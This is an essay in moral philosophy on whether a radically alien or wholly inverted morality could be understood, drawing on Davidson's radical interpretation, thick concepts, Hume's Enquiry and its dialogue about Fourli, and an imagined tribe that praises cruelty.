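# Could a radically alien morality be intelligible to us? Praise, blame and the common ground that interpretation needs

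## The question and the terms it needs

Peoples differ in what they praise and condemn. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a limit to these differences, or whether a people could have a morality so unlike ours that we could not understand it or even recognise it as a morality. Some philosophers think there is a limit, because nobody can identify a practice as moral without first taking some of its words and acts as praise and others as blame. Their opponents reply that a tribe might praise everything we condemn, and that we would have no trouble saying so.

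Imagine an interpreter living among people whose language no outsider has learned. They often use two words, "tavo" and "neshi", when they talk about one another's conduct. One day a woman divides a basket of fish among four households, and an old man watching says "tavo". A week later a man eats his catch alone, and the same old man says "neshi". The interpreter writes in her notebook that "tavo" may mean "right" and "neshi" may mean "wrong".

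The question marks are warranted because, on this evidence, "tavo" could simply mean "shares food", with no praise in it, or it could be a non-moral compliment, such as "well-mannered". She has also made the convenient assumption that the old man thinks well of sharing, as she does.

### Two kinds of polarity

An evaluation's polarity is its direction, for or against. The interpreter has two things to find out about it, and she doesn't separate them in her notebook.

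Polarity of role concerns how the words work in the strangers' life. Suppose people seek out as partners those they call "tavo", and hold them up to children as examples. They avoid anyone they call "neshi" and expect him to make amends. Then "tavo" works as praise and "neshi" as blame, whatever deeds the words pick out. Polarity of object concerns which kinds of conduct, character and states of affairs a people is for, and which it is against. In the story so far, the strangers are for sharing fish.

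Strangers can share one of these polarities with us without sharing the other. In a changed version of the story, the old man says "neshi" of the woman who divides her catch and "tavo" of the man who eats alone. Everything else stays the same. The neighbours turn cold towards whoever is neshi, which now means the woman, and she goes round the four households to make up for what she did. Parents still tell their children to be tavo. The interpreter would have good reason to go on treating "tavo" as a word of praise, since the strangers still use it the way we use praise, but she could no longer expect them to praise what she would praise. They share our polarity of role but, in the case of dividing a catch, not our polarity of object.

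Even that might be too quick, because she may learn that the strangers believe river fish carry a sickness that kills the old. If so, they think the woman put four households in danger, and the interpreter is against that too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) describes this as a prominent objection to reports of deep moral disagreement: people who share a general value may apply it in different circumstances, or disagree about what the circumstances are. The harder philosophical problem is what to say if the interpreter finds no such belief and the reversal extends from fish to everything else.

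### Interpreting from scratch

The interpreter has to work out what people mean, believe and want with no prior knowledge of their language or minds, a task philosophers call radical interpretation. The American philosopher Donald Davidson developed the idea from a thought experiment by his mentor W. V. Quine, in which a linguist translates an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour alone. Suppose the strangers have a descriptive word, "orum", which the interpreter suspects means "tree". Following the procedure in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, she first records single occasions, such as this speaker holding "Orum!" true at noon on Saturday with a tree in front of him. When she has enough of these, she concludes that speakers hold "Orum!" true when, and only when, they can see a tree. She then takes this as support for the claim about meaning that "Orum!"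 is true, when someone says it, if and only if there is a tree in view. This last step is risky because what a speaker holds true depends on both what his sentence means and what he believes, and she knows neither. If he says "Orum!" at a tall rock in the fog, "orum" may mean any tall thing, or he may have taken the rock for a tree. The basic problem of radical interpretation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, is that she cannot settle the meanings without the beliefs, or the beliefs without the meanings.

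The principle of charity gets the interpreter out of the circle by requiring her to take people to be largely right and coherent by her own lights. She assumes that the speaker reasons logically and that, about things in plain view, he believes what she would believe in his place. With his beliefs provisionally settled, she can work out his meanings. The principle also helps her catch her own mistakes. If she has translated "orum" as the name of a plant, and the strangers then seem to believe that orums have gills and swim upstream in spring, she should give up the translation before she credits them with that belief. Lander University's philosophy pages quote Quine's maxim that when people seem to assert something startlingly false, the likely cause is a hidden difference of language. The name "charity" is slightly misleading, since the principle has nothing to do with goodwill. On Davidson's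 view, a creature in whose behaviour we can find no consistency gives us nothing to interpret. The principle still allows for error, and the interpreter may revise any particular belief she has ascribed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading charity as an order to maximise agreement, because she should ascribe a false belief wherever her knowledge of the speaker makes that the more reasonable guess. A rival rule, the principle of humanity, emphasises this point by having her ascribe the beliefs and desires that would be understandable in someone in the speaker's position, including mistaken ones.

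"Tavo" is harder to interpret than "orum". The interpreter can see both the tree and the woman dividing the fish. But if the old man has in mind the rightness of dividing them, that is not a separate thing in the scene that she can point to. Davidson held that charity covers values as well as beliefs about trees, but his critics dispute this.

### Thin and thick concepts

The notebook entry assumes that the strangers have concepts as general as "right" and "wrong". These are thin concepts, which mainly evaluate, whereas thick concepts both evaluate and describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the difference with "bad" and "selfish". If we call an act bad, we say very little about what sort of act it was, but an act can be selfish only if the agent gave herself a certain priority over others. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced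 the label "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), although R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, had drawn a similar distinction between two sorts of evaluative word in 1952. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reports that Williams considered thick concepts both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world", meaning that they typically indicate a reason to do something and that whether they apply depends on how things are.

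If the strangers use "tavo" only when someone gives away food or tools, the word is probably thick, something like "generous". If they also use it for a witness who told an awkward truth and a boy who went back into a burning hut, it begins to look thin.

Thick words describe something and also praise or blame it. In English, "thrifty" praises much the same way of handling money that "stingy" blames. So in the altered story, the interpreter should not translate "neshi" as "generous", even if the two words fit exactly the same acts. "Showy" or "wasteful" might be nearer, and either would make the blame much less strange. She also needs evidence from more than one occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* notes that many writers think a thick concept's polarity, usually called "evaluative valence" in the philosophical literature, can change with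 the context.

An interpreter may find no thin words, such as "good" or "right". Williams imagined a "hypertraditional society", very uniform and hardly reflective, whose members use only thick concepts, such as generosity. He thought that people come to use "good" and "bad" when they stand back from their practices and ask whether this is the right way to go on, which the members of this society never do. If he is right, a people could praise and blame one another without having a word that means "right". Hare and others hold that nobody could grasp a concept like generosity without already grasping goodness, which would make Williams's society impossible.

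### Four ways for a morality to be alien

A morality may be alien because it weighs shared values differently. David Wong, a philosopher who defends a form of relativism, contrasts moralities centred on relationships, which emphasise family and community, with moralities centred on rights, which emphasise individual freedom. Someone who grew up with either can usually understand the other, since she cares to some degree about both sets of values.

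An alien morality may instead value unfamiliar things. The strangers might say "tavo", with every sign of admiration, of the way a person walks past a certain hill, where the interpreter had not noticed anything to admire or deplore. J. David Velleman, another relativist, thinks such differences are deep because communities differ even in the types of action they make available to their members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his position, two communities that do not have the same actions to judge cannot straightforwardly disagree about them.

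A third possibility is inversion, where a people favors everything we oppose and opposes everything we favor. A people might also have nothing like praise and blame. They would be stranger than Williams's hypertraditional society, which lacks only the most general words. They would have no word that does what "tavo" does, although they might still fear one another, strike bargains and obey orders.

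In terms of polarity, a people that only weighs values differently agrees with us on role and largely on objects. A people with unfamiliar values keeps the role but attaches it to things our own morality doesn't cover. A people with an inverted morality also keeps the role but reverses every object. A people without praise or blame lacks the role itself, and it is doubtful whether what remains should still be called "morality". Hardly anyone denies that people with different moralities can weigh the same things differently. The arguments about intelligibility concern the more extreme cases, especially inversion.

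"Ours" is a simplification throughout this report. Critics have complained that anthropologists treat cultures as uniform and static when most contain plenty of dissent. The complaint applies as much to the interpreter's own culture as to the one she is visiting.

### Four grades of understanding

"Intelligible", like "alien", can mean several things. The interpreter might learn to predict when the strangers will say "tavo", including in situations that are new to everyone. She might be able to translate the word. She might understand what the strangers get from sorting conduct in this way. Or she might be able to adopt the practice herself, using the word sincerely in running her own life.

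Philosophers disagree about how these are connected. Hare thought that an outsider could learn to predict how people apply a word like "chaste" by noticing how new cases resemble old ones, with no feeling for the sexual morality behind it. John McDowell, a South African-born philosopher, argued that she could not, because only someone with a hold on the evaluative outlook can see the resemblances that matter. If he is right, even prediction requires some sense of the point. Williams sided with McDowell, but he asked only that an anthropologist grasp the point imaginatively, which she can do without accepting it. He also thought that she could learn to speak the strangers' language and still be unable to say the same things in her own. An example is "gopa", a word the philosopher Allan Gibbard invented for a favourable thick concept with no English equivalent. So translation may fail even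 when she has a sense of the point. Adoption may be harder still. Carol Rovane, who defends relativism as a doctrine of separate moral worlds, thinks that people in different worlds might be unable to teach or learn from one another.

In the altered story of the fish, the interpreter can predict that sharing will earn a "neshi" and can translate passably, yet she may have no idea why anyone would blame a woman for feeding her neighbours. Whether she understands the strangers' morality depends on which grade of understanding we mean, and disputes about alien moralities often arise because the two sides mean different grades. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, makes translation the test and argues that we can make no sense of a language that fails completely to translate into ours. A fieldworker who says she never saw the point of her hosts' sense of shame does not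 contradict him. *Thick description, fat syntax, and alternative conceptual systems* (1997) explains in a similar way the dispute between philosophers who doubt that we could ascribe beliefs and desires to radically different people and anthropologists who report having met people who think very differently. It argues that they may both be right, because anthropologists can describe alien states of mind in terms other than beliefs and desires, closer to those of some cognitive psychology.

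### Relativism and tolerance

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's standards. "Polygamy is wrong" might then be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Philosophers call this metaethical relativism when distinguishing it from descriptive relativism, the empirical claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread and matter much more than the agreements. Neither is a claim about what we can understand, and an interpreter has to understand the strangers' morality before she can reach a verdict on it. Once she has worked out that they blame people for sharing, she may conclude that they are mistaken, or that sharing is wrong relative to their standards and right relative to hers.

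Most arguments for metaethical relativism begin from descriptive relativism. If we could recognise a people's judgements as moral only by finding them largely in agreement with our own, we could reject descriptive relativism without any fieldwork, and metaethical relativism would lose its usual support. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally accept that even very deep disagreement would not by itself make moral truth relative, since reasoning might still be able to resolve it.

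Tolerance raises the practical question of whether one ought to leave people alone when they act on moral judgements one rejects. Most philosophers deny that relativism requires tolerance, though many people suppose it does. Understanding a morality does not require tolerating it either. Seeing why the strangers shame the woman with the fish may be what leads an interpreter to take her side.

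## Hume's argument from words of praise and blame

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), set out to discover what the qualities people admire have in common. According to *Hume's Ethics* (2023), it was his favourite among his works and the one he wanted readers to take as authoritative. In its opening section, *Of the General Principles of Morals*, he proposes to list every quality of mind that earns a person esteem or contempt. He thinks a philosopher can do this by asking whether he would like a given quality to be ascribed to him, and whether a friend or an enemy would ascribe it. Language also helps, because he thinks every language has some words for character that are "taken in a good sense" and others that are taken in a bad one, and that anyone slightly acquainted with the language can sort them. The philosopher uses reasoning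 only afterwards, to find out what the esteemed qualities share and what the blamed ones share.

### The argument in steps

Hume never laid the argument out in premises, and its parts lie scattered through the *Enquiry*. Put together, they run roughly as follows.

1. Every language has words that its speakers use to praise people and words that they use to blame them.
2. Someone who knows a little of the language can tell the two sets apart, and can use them to list the qualities its speakers esteem and the qualities they blame.
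3. Such words could mean something to their users only if human beings already liked some qualities and disliked others.
4. A speaker who uses these words expects his hearers to share his feeling, so the feeling must be one that human beings have in common.
5. The esteemed qualities all turn out to be useful or agreeable, either to their possessor or to other people, and the blamed ones turn out to be the reverse.
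6. Therefore, the moralities of all peoples have a common basis in the human liking for what is useful or agreeable.

The claim about every language is empirical, and Hume wrote long before there were cross-cultural surveys that might support it. He argues more carefully for premise 3, that the words depend on an earlier feeling. Sceptics had held that politicians invented morality to make people easier to govern. Hume replies that a politician who coined "honourable" and "shameful" for an audience with no such feelings could never have made himself understood. This is persuasive, but it shows only that people must have had some likes and dislikes, not which ones. Hume also concedes that education can sometimes create a feeling of approval with no natural root, as he thinks it does in superstitious observances.

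The claim about shared feeling (premise 4) rests on a contrast Hume draws between two ways of speaking in the conclusion of the *Enquiry*. A man who calls someone his enemy or his rival speaks "the language of self-love". If he calls the same person vicious or depraved, he takes a point of view that he expects his audience to share. This distinguishes blame from mere dislike well, but the audience he has in mind may be his village rather than mankind. Hume himself says that words of praise and blame must be applied according to the general interests of the community, and a community may have an interest in robbing its neighbours.

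### Telling praise from blame

The test of friend and enemy works for a philosopher listing the compliments in his own language. The interpreter cannot ask herself how she would feel about being called "tavo" until she knows what it means. She has to watch how people treat those they call tavo, and how the people called tavo behave. Some kinds of behaviour suggest that the word expresses praise and others that it expresses blame, but all of them can mislead her.

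| Sign | Suggests | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: people give someone gifts, honours or their company | Praise | They may be buying off a man they fear |
| Imitation: others copy what he did | Praise | They may envy his success and despise him |
| Teaching: parents hold him up to their children as an example | Praise | They may be teaching a useful trick, with no admiration in it |
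| Pride: he boasts of what he did | Praise | He may enjoy defying everyone else |
| Punishment: people hurt, fine or avoid him | Blame | He may be undergoing an initiation, or carrying a disease |
| Apology: he says he is sorry and makes amends | Blame | He may only be polite, or sorry for an accident |
| Concealment: he hides what he did | Blame | He may be modest about a kindness, or want privacy |
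| Shame: he blushes and looks away | Blame | Praise in public can have the same effect |

Even rewards and punishments, which seem the plainest evidence of praise and blame, are only as reliable as the interpreter's idea of what the strangers want. If the neighbours leave a heap of shells at a man's door, she can't tell whether it is a tribute or an insult until she knows what they think of shells. Several signs together are better evidence. Fear might explain why people give a man gifts, but it is a less likely explanation if they also bring up their children to resemble him.

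Even then, the praise she has found may not be moral, since a fine singer also has admirers, pupils and imitators. The signs of blame are more useful here, because nobody expects a bad singer to make amends. Hume had less need to separate moral praise from other praise, because his catalogue of merit includes wit and cheerfulness as well as justice.

In *A Dialogue*, a short piece attached to the *Enquiry*, Hume introduces Palamedes, a traveller who badly misjudged praise and blame while living in a country named Fourli. Palamedes had to learn what each word described and then, separately, whether it praised or blamed. One word described a character he thought so bad that he took it for the greatest possible insult, until he heard a man apply it in company to his own closest friend. Another time he tried to end a quarrel by repeating to one man what he took to be compliments from the other.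 He had understood the words perfectly, but in Fourli they were a deadly insult, and he made the quarrel irreparable. In both cases he had consulted his own feelings about the description to decide whether the words praised or blamed, and the Fourlians' reactions corrected him. Reactions could be hard to interpret too, as one of his friends there joked from morning to night and Palamedes could hardly ever tell whether he was serious.

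### Agreement that is only verbal

Suppose the interpreter avoids these mistakes and establishes that "tavo" is praise. She may still know very little about what the strangers admire. Hume explains why in *Of the Standard of Taste*, using an example from literary criticism. Critics all applaud elegance and simplicity in writing and condemn affectation, but when they discuss particular books, they turn out to mean quite different things by these words. Something similar happens in morals. Writers of all nations and ages praise justice, humanity, prudence and veracity, and people usually credit this to reason, which leads everyone to the same opinions. Hume accepts this explanation as far as the agreement is real, but he thinks some of the apparent agreement comes from language alone. "Virtue" and its equivalents already imply praise, so nobody who knows such a word can use it to condemn.

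Homer, for example, presents Ulysses as prudent, and his Ulysses lies often, seems to enjoy it, and does it even when he has nothing to gain. The French writer Fénelon, who made a hero of Ulysses's son, also recommends prudence, but the son faces great danger rather than lie.

Hume's other example is the Koran, whose admirers pointed to its excellent moral precepts. He answers that the Arabic words for equity, justice, temperance, meekness and charity must always have expressed praise, so anyone who recommended these things showed only that he knew Arabic. To find out what Muhammad really approved of, Hume says, we should look at the particular deeds that the narrative praises, which he claims include acts of treachery, cruelty and revenge. He cites no passage, and his contempt for the book is obvious, so the charge is weak evidence about Islam. His point about language doesn't depend on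 the charge, since it applies equally to a Christian sermon in favour of charity.

The warning also applies to Hume's evidence. In the *Enquiry*'s section on benevolence, Hume claims that every language has equivalents of "humane", "merciful" and "generous", and that they everywhere express the highest merit. But a translator chooses between "generous" and "wasteful" according to whether the speakers admire people who give freely. Her dictionary will therefore seem to prove that everybody admires generosity, whatever the speakers think of giving.

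Agreement in such words sometimes has content. Hume notes that a word like "charity" means something besides praise, and a people who use it favourably must approve of some conduct of that sort. How much they share with us depends on which acts they count as charity. So an interpreter who has established that "tavo" is a word of praise knows its polarity of role, but she can find its polarity of object only by seeing which acts people apply it to. The fact that every language has words of praise, which a newcomer can recognise, doesn't help her with this. Hume has to rely on another claim to show that there is a common basis in what people praise, namely that esteemed qualities are everywhere useful or agreeable, which he defends at length in discussing Palamedes' story.

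### The country of Fourli

The hero of the story is Alcheic, whom everyone in Fourli regards as a perfect character. He courts a young male student, with the approval of the best company in town, and he has married his own sister. He once killed an innocent person whom he had every duty to protect, because he was short of money, and he makes no secret of it. His countrymen admire him most for murdering Usbek, a friend who had saved his life. He and twenty or thirty others attacked Usbek without warning. When his health fails, Alcheic hangs himself, and people generally applaud him for it. Table manners in Fourli are odd too. When Palamedes offers some of his roast chicken to a guest who has brought less to eat, the whole company smiles at his simplicity.

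The narrator protests that such manners are "scarcely compatible with human nature". Palamedes reveals that he has been describing the ancient Greeks, especially the Athenians, whom the narrator greatly admires. Athenian law allowed a man to marry his half-sister. The innocent victim was a newborn, whom Greek parents might leave to die. Usbek stands for Julius Caesar, and the Athenians put up statues to Brutus and Cassius, who helped kill him.

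The narrator has just called a morality impossible because he can't imagine people living by it, and the disclosure shows that he has read about these people for years. It should embarrass anyone who reasons as he did. It is weaker evidence that Athenian values were the reverse of his, because Hume has Palamedes build Alcheic out of several men, one of them a Roman, and leave out that Usbek, who stands for Caesar, had seized power illegally. Palamedes admits this omission, but says he also left out a fact that counts against the assassins, who had sworn loyalty to Caesar a few days before they killed him.

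The narrator replies with the same trick. He imagines telling the Athenians about a nation where men boast of seducing their friends' wives, take pride in obeying a tyrant, and must fight to the death over a joke. Parents there shut some of their children up in prisons so that another child can inherit everything. Palamedes recognises the French, with their duels and convents, and says the example supports his own view. He argues that if two such civilised peoples would despise each other's best men, then moral judgements rest mainly on fashion, custom and law, and are all uncertain. He sounds more like a sceptic than a relativist, which is typical of the period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers before the twentieth century seldom discussed relativism as a separate position.

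### The reply from usefulness and pleasure

Hume's narrator answers that the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south only because the ground slopes differently, since both rise in the same mountain and gravity moves them both. He first lists what an Athenian and a Frenchman of merit would share, including good sense, humanity, truth, justice and courage. The list proves very little by the standard of Hume's own essay on taste, because all these words already imply praise.

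Hume's narrator does better when he explains particular practices. An Athenian who abandoned his newborn child would say that he did it out of love, because the poverty it would inherit from him was worse than a death it could not dread. The men who killed a tyrant wanted to recover public liberty, and his power protected him from open revolt. Defenders of duelling say that it makes people polite. In each case the narrator finds an aim that his readers share, and traces the difference to other causes. People may disagree about what is useful, or live in different circumstances, as when a nation at war celebrates military virtues. Custom may also lead them to favour one good at the expense of another. The French, he suggests, have given up some domestic happiness for livelier company. He also allows for chance, and cannot explain why the Greeks were always dancing while the Romans thought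 it disgraceful.

If people praise tyrannicide because they believe it useful, they should stop when they come to believe it harmful. Hume reports that this happened. The ancients thought that assassination rid the world of some tyrants and frightened the rest. Later experience suggested that it made princes more suspicious and cruel, and Brutus ceased to be a model. Similarly, people praise giving money to beggars until they decide that it encourages idleness. Hume's examples are brief, and he does not document whether the belief or the praise changed first, but his theory predicts changes of this kind.

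The reply makes the Athenians much easier to understand, and it shows that the case of the abandoned child is not the reversal of values it seemed to be. But it covers only two peoples, and Palamedes has already said that these are supposed to be the most alike of any ancient and modern peoples. He wants to know how much greater the difference must be between nations with little in common. The narrator can offer only the generalisation that people have always recommended qualities as virtues because they are useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others.

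Palamedes then names two men who don't seem to fit this account. Diogenes, the ancient Greek philosopher, tried to depend on nobody, took pride in his superiority and indulged his appetites in public. Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, tried never to forget his dependence, cultivated contempt for himself and refused even innocent pleasures in private. Each was widely admired in his own age as a model to imitate. The narrator gives way, saying that an experiment that works in air may fail in a vacuum, and that when superstition or philosophical enthusiasm leads people into such "artificial lives", nobody can be sure what will please them.

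Hume has conceded a good deal, since his theory now covers only people who live by the maxims of ordinary life, and he has to decide whose lives are ordinary. His generalisation about what people recommend also looks false as it stands, because Pascal's admirers held him up for imitation even though, according to Palamedes, he embraced austerities for their own sake, in order to suffer. Yet Palamedes easily explains what both Pascal and Diogenes were trying to do, so a life can apparently fall outside Hume's common basis and still make sense to us.

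### Could any code count as useful or agreeable?

Hume illustrates his formula with an imaginary bridegroom called Cleanthes. One acquaintance praises his fairness and kindness, which are useful to others. Another praises his hard work at the law, which is useful to Cleanthes himself. A third admires his wit, which is agreeable to company, and a fourth mentions his serenity, which is agreeable to Cleanthes.

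Hume's formula excludes nothing if its words are read loosely enough. People generally enjoy contemplating what they admire. If that makes a quality "agreeable to others", the formula fits every possible moral code, including one that admires treachery. "Useful" can be read just as loosely. Hume says it must mean useful for somebody's interest, but a people who thought pain good for the soul could still praise torture as useful.

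Hume evidently meant something narrower, because he names qualities that fail the test. Celibacy, fasting, penance, humility, silence and the other "monkish virtues" do nothing for a man's fortune, his company or his enjoyment, so he counts them as vices. Many people have called them virtues, but he replies that nobody who judges by natural, unprejudiced reason does so. A monk would reply that fasting is very useful because it helps him reach heaven. If Hume accepts that as usefulness, the monkish virtues count as virtues again, along with anything else that a people believes its gods will reward. If he rejects it, he has to explain why, because he was willing to explain Athenian praise of tyrannicide by what the Athenians believed about its effects, whether or not they were right. Although no conclusion of reasoning seemed more certain to Hume than his theory, he wondered why, if something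 so obvious was true, mankind had not accepted it long ago.

Taken narrowly, the formula does rule out a people who admire harm for its own sake. It does so because of what human beings happen to like, whereas the British philosopher Philippa Foot later argued that the idea of a moral value itself sets limits. Hume could imagine an exception, a creature of pure malice whose sentiments would all be "inverted", so that misery and disorder pleased it and justice made it uneasy. He doubted that any human being had ever been like that, but he could say what the creature would like and dislike. If such creatures could live together long enough to have a language, they could presumably have one set of words for what pleased them and another for what did not.

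## The tribe that inverts every value

Hume imagined a single creature whose sentiments were all inverted. A whole people like that, with a language and a way of bringing up children, is a harder case for anyone who believes in a common basis of morality.

Suppose the interpreter visits another valley, where people also say "tavo" and "neshi". A man invites his brother to a feast and sells him to slavers, and the guests say "tavo". They also say it of a girl who holds a puppy in the fire, and of a guide who sends a thirsty traveller away from the well. They bring these people gifts, tell their children to be like them, and listen with pleasure when the man boasts about selling his brother. They call a woman neshi for sitting up all night with a sick neighbour, and she blushes when anyone mentions it. The interpreter looks for a hidden belief, like the belief that river fish carry a sickness,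 and finds none. The strangers know that the puppy suffers, and they tell the interpreter that the act was tavo because it suffered.

If the story makes sense, it refutes the view that we can recognise a morality only by finding that it largely agrees with our own. The argument has five steps.

1. We can tell that a word expresses praise from how people treat those they apply it to.
2. We can find out separately which acts they apply it to.
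3. Nothing we learn in the first way limits what we may find in the second.
4. So we could discover a people who praise everything we condemn and blame everything we admire.
5. We could therefore identify and describe a morality that agreed with ours about nothing.

The sociologist Steven Lukes defends something close to step 1 in his half of Lukes and Runciman's *Relativism* (1974). He denies that an interpreter must share any moral truths with a people to identify their moral beliefs. Following the philosopher John Ladd, he suggests looking for the rules of conduct to which they give special authority, for example in serious talks to children, speeches at weddings and curing ceremonies, and the airing of disputes. Lukes sees no theoretical limit to the concepts a society could use in this way. By this test, if the elders of the valley solemnly urge every bride and groom to deceive each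 other, deceit is part of their morality.

### The clash of role and extension

The interpreter now has good evidence for two opposite translations.

| Evidence | What she has observed | Translation of "tavo" it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The strangers apply "tavo" to cruelty, betrayal and lying, as she applies "wrong" | "Wrong" |
| Role | They reward tavo conduct, teach it to their children and take pride in it | "Right" |

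If she chooses "wrong", she has to report that these people honour wrongdoers, urge their children to do wrong, and blush when someone catches them doing right. They would all be deliberate sinners, though she has never seen one of them treat a tavo act as something to regret. If she chooses "right", she has to report that they think it right to burn puppies and sell their brothers. This fits the gifts and the boasting. But she originally guessed that "tavo" meant "right" partly because the old man said it about sharing food, and she has now lost that reason for preferring "right" to other compliments. In this valley it could mean "formidable" or "daring".

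She could leave the word untranslated and add the note "high praise, used for cruelty and treachery". That would be accurate, but it would not tell her readers whether the praise is moral, or what the strangers admire in cruelty and treachery.

### Smaller reversals

Some reversals present no such difficulty, and the easiest to understand affects only the words. In Bulgaria people traditionally shake their heads for yes and nod for no, and a visitor who knows this has nothing more to explain. Similarly, a people might say "tavo" of a cruel man and then shun him until he made amends. "Tavo" would then mean "wrong", since both its role and its extension support that translation, and the strangers would share the interpreter's values.

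Another people might reverse their values only towards outsiders. They rob and deceive foreigners, sing about it afterwards, and despise anyone who lets a foreigner go. This is easy to understand because the raiders bring the plunder home to people they care about. C. S. Lewis (1952) observes in *Mere Christianity* that people have disagreed about whether to be unselfish only to their families, to their countrymen or to everyone, but have always agreed that one ought not to put oneself first. He also notes that in war each side pays the other's traitors and still regards them as vermin. If the raiders despise a foreigner who opens his village gate to them, they condemn treachery even when they profit from it. A people who tortured captives for no gain would be harder to understand. Loyalty to their families would not explain it, so the interpreter would look for revenge, fear or contempt.

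A people might also reverse its values in one domain of conduct. Poker players admire a good bluff, and even the loser may praise it, but they expect honest dealing and prompt payment. A village could treat the sale of goats the same way. MacIntyre (1994) points out in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* that peoples do differ a good deal over lying. Some permit or even require lies that protect a household from persecutors, witches or foreign tax-collectors, or that keep frightening news from the dangerously ill. Which lies they allow depends on who they think needs protection. If the strangers blame a healer for telling a dying man the truth, the interpreter can understand them without giving up any of her values.

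In each of these cases, she explains what has changed by pointing to something that hasn't, such as loyalty, the enjoyment of a game or care for the sick. When a people still praises and blames but inverts every value, she has nothing of that kind left to explain the change.

### Treachery and false arithmetic

Lewis thought nobody could imagine such a people. He asked his readers to think of a country where people admired soldiers for running away, or where a man was proud of "double-crossing all the people who had been kindest to him". He said they might as well try to imagine a country where two and two made five.

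It is unclear what kind of impossibility he has in mind. We know without surveying the world's countries that two and two do not make five in any of them. If a people seemed to say that they did, we would conclude that their word "five" meant four, and we could check by watching them count eggs. Davidson based a general argument on this kind of retranslation. But in the case of "tavo", the same kind of check counts against retranslation, because the longer the interpreter watches how the strangers use the word, the more it looks like praise.

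Lewis's evidence is historical. He thinks that anyone who compares the moral teaching of the Egyptians, Babylonians, Hindus, Chinese, Greeks and Romans will be struck by how similar it is. Some of the similarity may be only verbal, as Hume warned. It supports the claim that no country of traitors has existed, but it cannot show that none could exist. Lewis even allows that an odd individual may have no idea of decent behaviour, just as some people are colour-blind, though he could hardly have allowed that two and two might really make five for someone.

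He gives two reasons for classing morality with mathematics rather than with conventions such as driving on the left. First, conventions can differ to any extent, whereas moralities differ rather little, which is the historical claim again. Second, we think some moralities are better than others, so we must be measuring them all by a standard that none of us invented. If this is right, the people of the valley are mistaken. But a mistake can still be intelligible, as a wrong sum can be to a teacher.

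Perhaps Lewis meant only that his listeners could not imagine feeling proud of such things themselves. Most of them probably couldn't, but Hume's narrator felt the same about the customs of Fourli.

The details of Lewis's example suggest a better argument. A man can double-cross only people who trust him, and it is hard to see why anyone in that country would trust him.

### Promising, speaking truly and teaching

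Suppose one of the strangers says, "I'll meet you at the ford with my canoe." His hearer has a reason to walk to the ford only if people who say such things usually turn up. If the strangers broke every agreement, nobody would rely on one, and soon there would be no agreements to break. They must therefore keep most of their agreements, even if they admire only the people who break them.

The British philosopher Peter Winch made a more radical claim about truthfulness in his essay "Nature and Convention" (1960). In a passage that MacIntyre quotes, Winch says it would be "nonsense" to call truth-telling a social convention if this meant that some human society might not generally adhere to it. Suppose the strangers always said "orum" when there was no tree in view and never when there was one. The interpreter would conclude that "orum" meant "no tree", and that the strangers were telling the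 truth. If they said it at random instead, neither she nor a local child could learn what it meant, because it would mean nothing. David Lewis, an American philosopher of language, similarly held that a people's choice of language is conventional, but that being truthful in whatever language one's neighbours use is not.

This argument is strong against a society in which lying is the rule, but weaker against one that admires lies, because people can admire what they seldom do. MacIntyre notes that even habitual liars tell the truth far more often than they lie, and that a lie succeeds only because hearers take truthfulness for granted. He also distinguishes two rules that children learn. They learn to assert only what is true as they learn to talk. Later, usually when an adult first catches them in a lie, they learn that lying is wrong, a rule whose exceptions vary from culture to culture.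 Winch's argument shows that every people must follow the first rule most of the time, but not obviously that they must also teach the second. The strangers might routinely tell the truth about trees and fish without admiring it, and save their praise for an impressive lie.

An ideal can make sense even though it depends on most people falling short of it. Many Christians have admired celibacy, which would put an end to Christians if they all practised it. So it is not necessarily absurd to hold up as a model something that would destroy the language if everyone did it.

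The tribe must also teach its language. A child in the valley learns what "tavo" means because adults apply it consistently and correct her when she gets it wrong. They must also feed her for years before she can betray anybody. Perhaps they are ashamed of all this. They would then blame themselves for much of every day, which is strange, though religious people who regard themselves as constant sinners are not far from this.

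The parents' honesty and patience point to a flaw in the argument for the inverted tribe. The interpreter learned that "tavo" was praise from the way the strangers reward people who are tavo and honestly teach the word to their children. But we value honest teaching and rewarding people who have earned it, so strangers who opposed everything we value would oppose these too. They would cheat the traitor of his gifts and mislead their children about what is tavo. When the guests call the man who sold his brother "tavo", they might be lying, since lying would also be tavo. To make amends, the woman who nursed her neighbour would presumably have to make her ill again, and the neighbour would have to accept this as an apology.

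Step 3 of the argument assumes that we learn nothing about what a people praises by finding out how it praises. This is plausible for any one kind of conduct, such as dividing a catch of fish, but not for all conduct together, because praising, rewarding and teaching are themselves conduct. If a people reversed its values about these too, and lived accordingly, the interpreter would no longer have any evidence that "tavo" was praise. A defender of the example can exempt these practices from the inversion. That leaves a people who admire cruelty and treachery but reward fairly, teach honestly and keep most of their promises, which is still horribly alien but does not invert every value.

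### A tribe that could not last

We cannot dismiss the inverted tribe just because it might soon die out. Its hunters might desert one another, its sick might go without water, and many of its children might not grow up, but we can predict this only if we understand what the tribe values. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required celibacy of all their members and depended on converts and adopted children. They have almost died out, but we can still understand their ideal.

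A people might also survive without making sense to us. The people of the valley could go on admiring treachery for centuries if a rich neighbouring tribe fed them and raised their infants, and the interpreter might still not understand why they admired it.

Lukes doubts that the need to survive sets much of a limit, since it is not obvious that every society gives survival priority. He cites *The Mountain People*, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik of Uganda, as horrifying evidence that a society of sorts can survive on codes very different from those we value. Turnbull saw the Ik during a famine, and later researchers have disputed his picture of them. Even if he was right, hungry people can stop helping one another, and even let others starve, without admiring harm.

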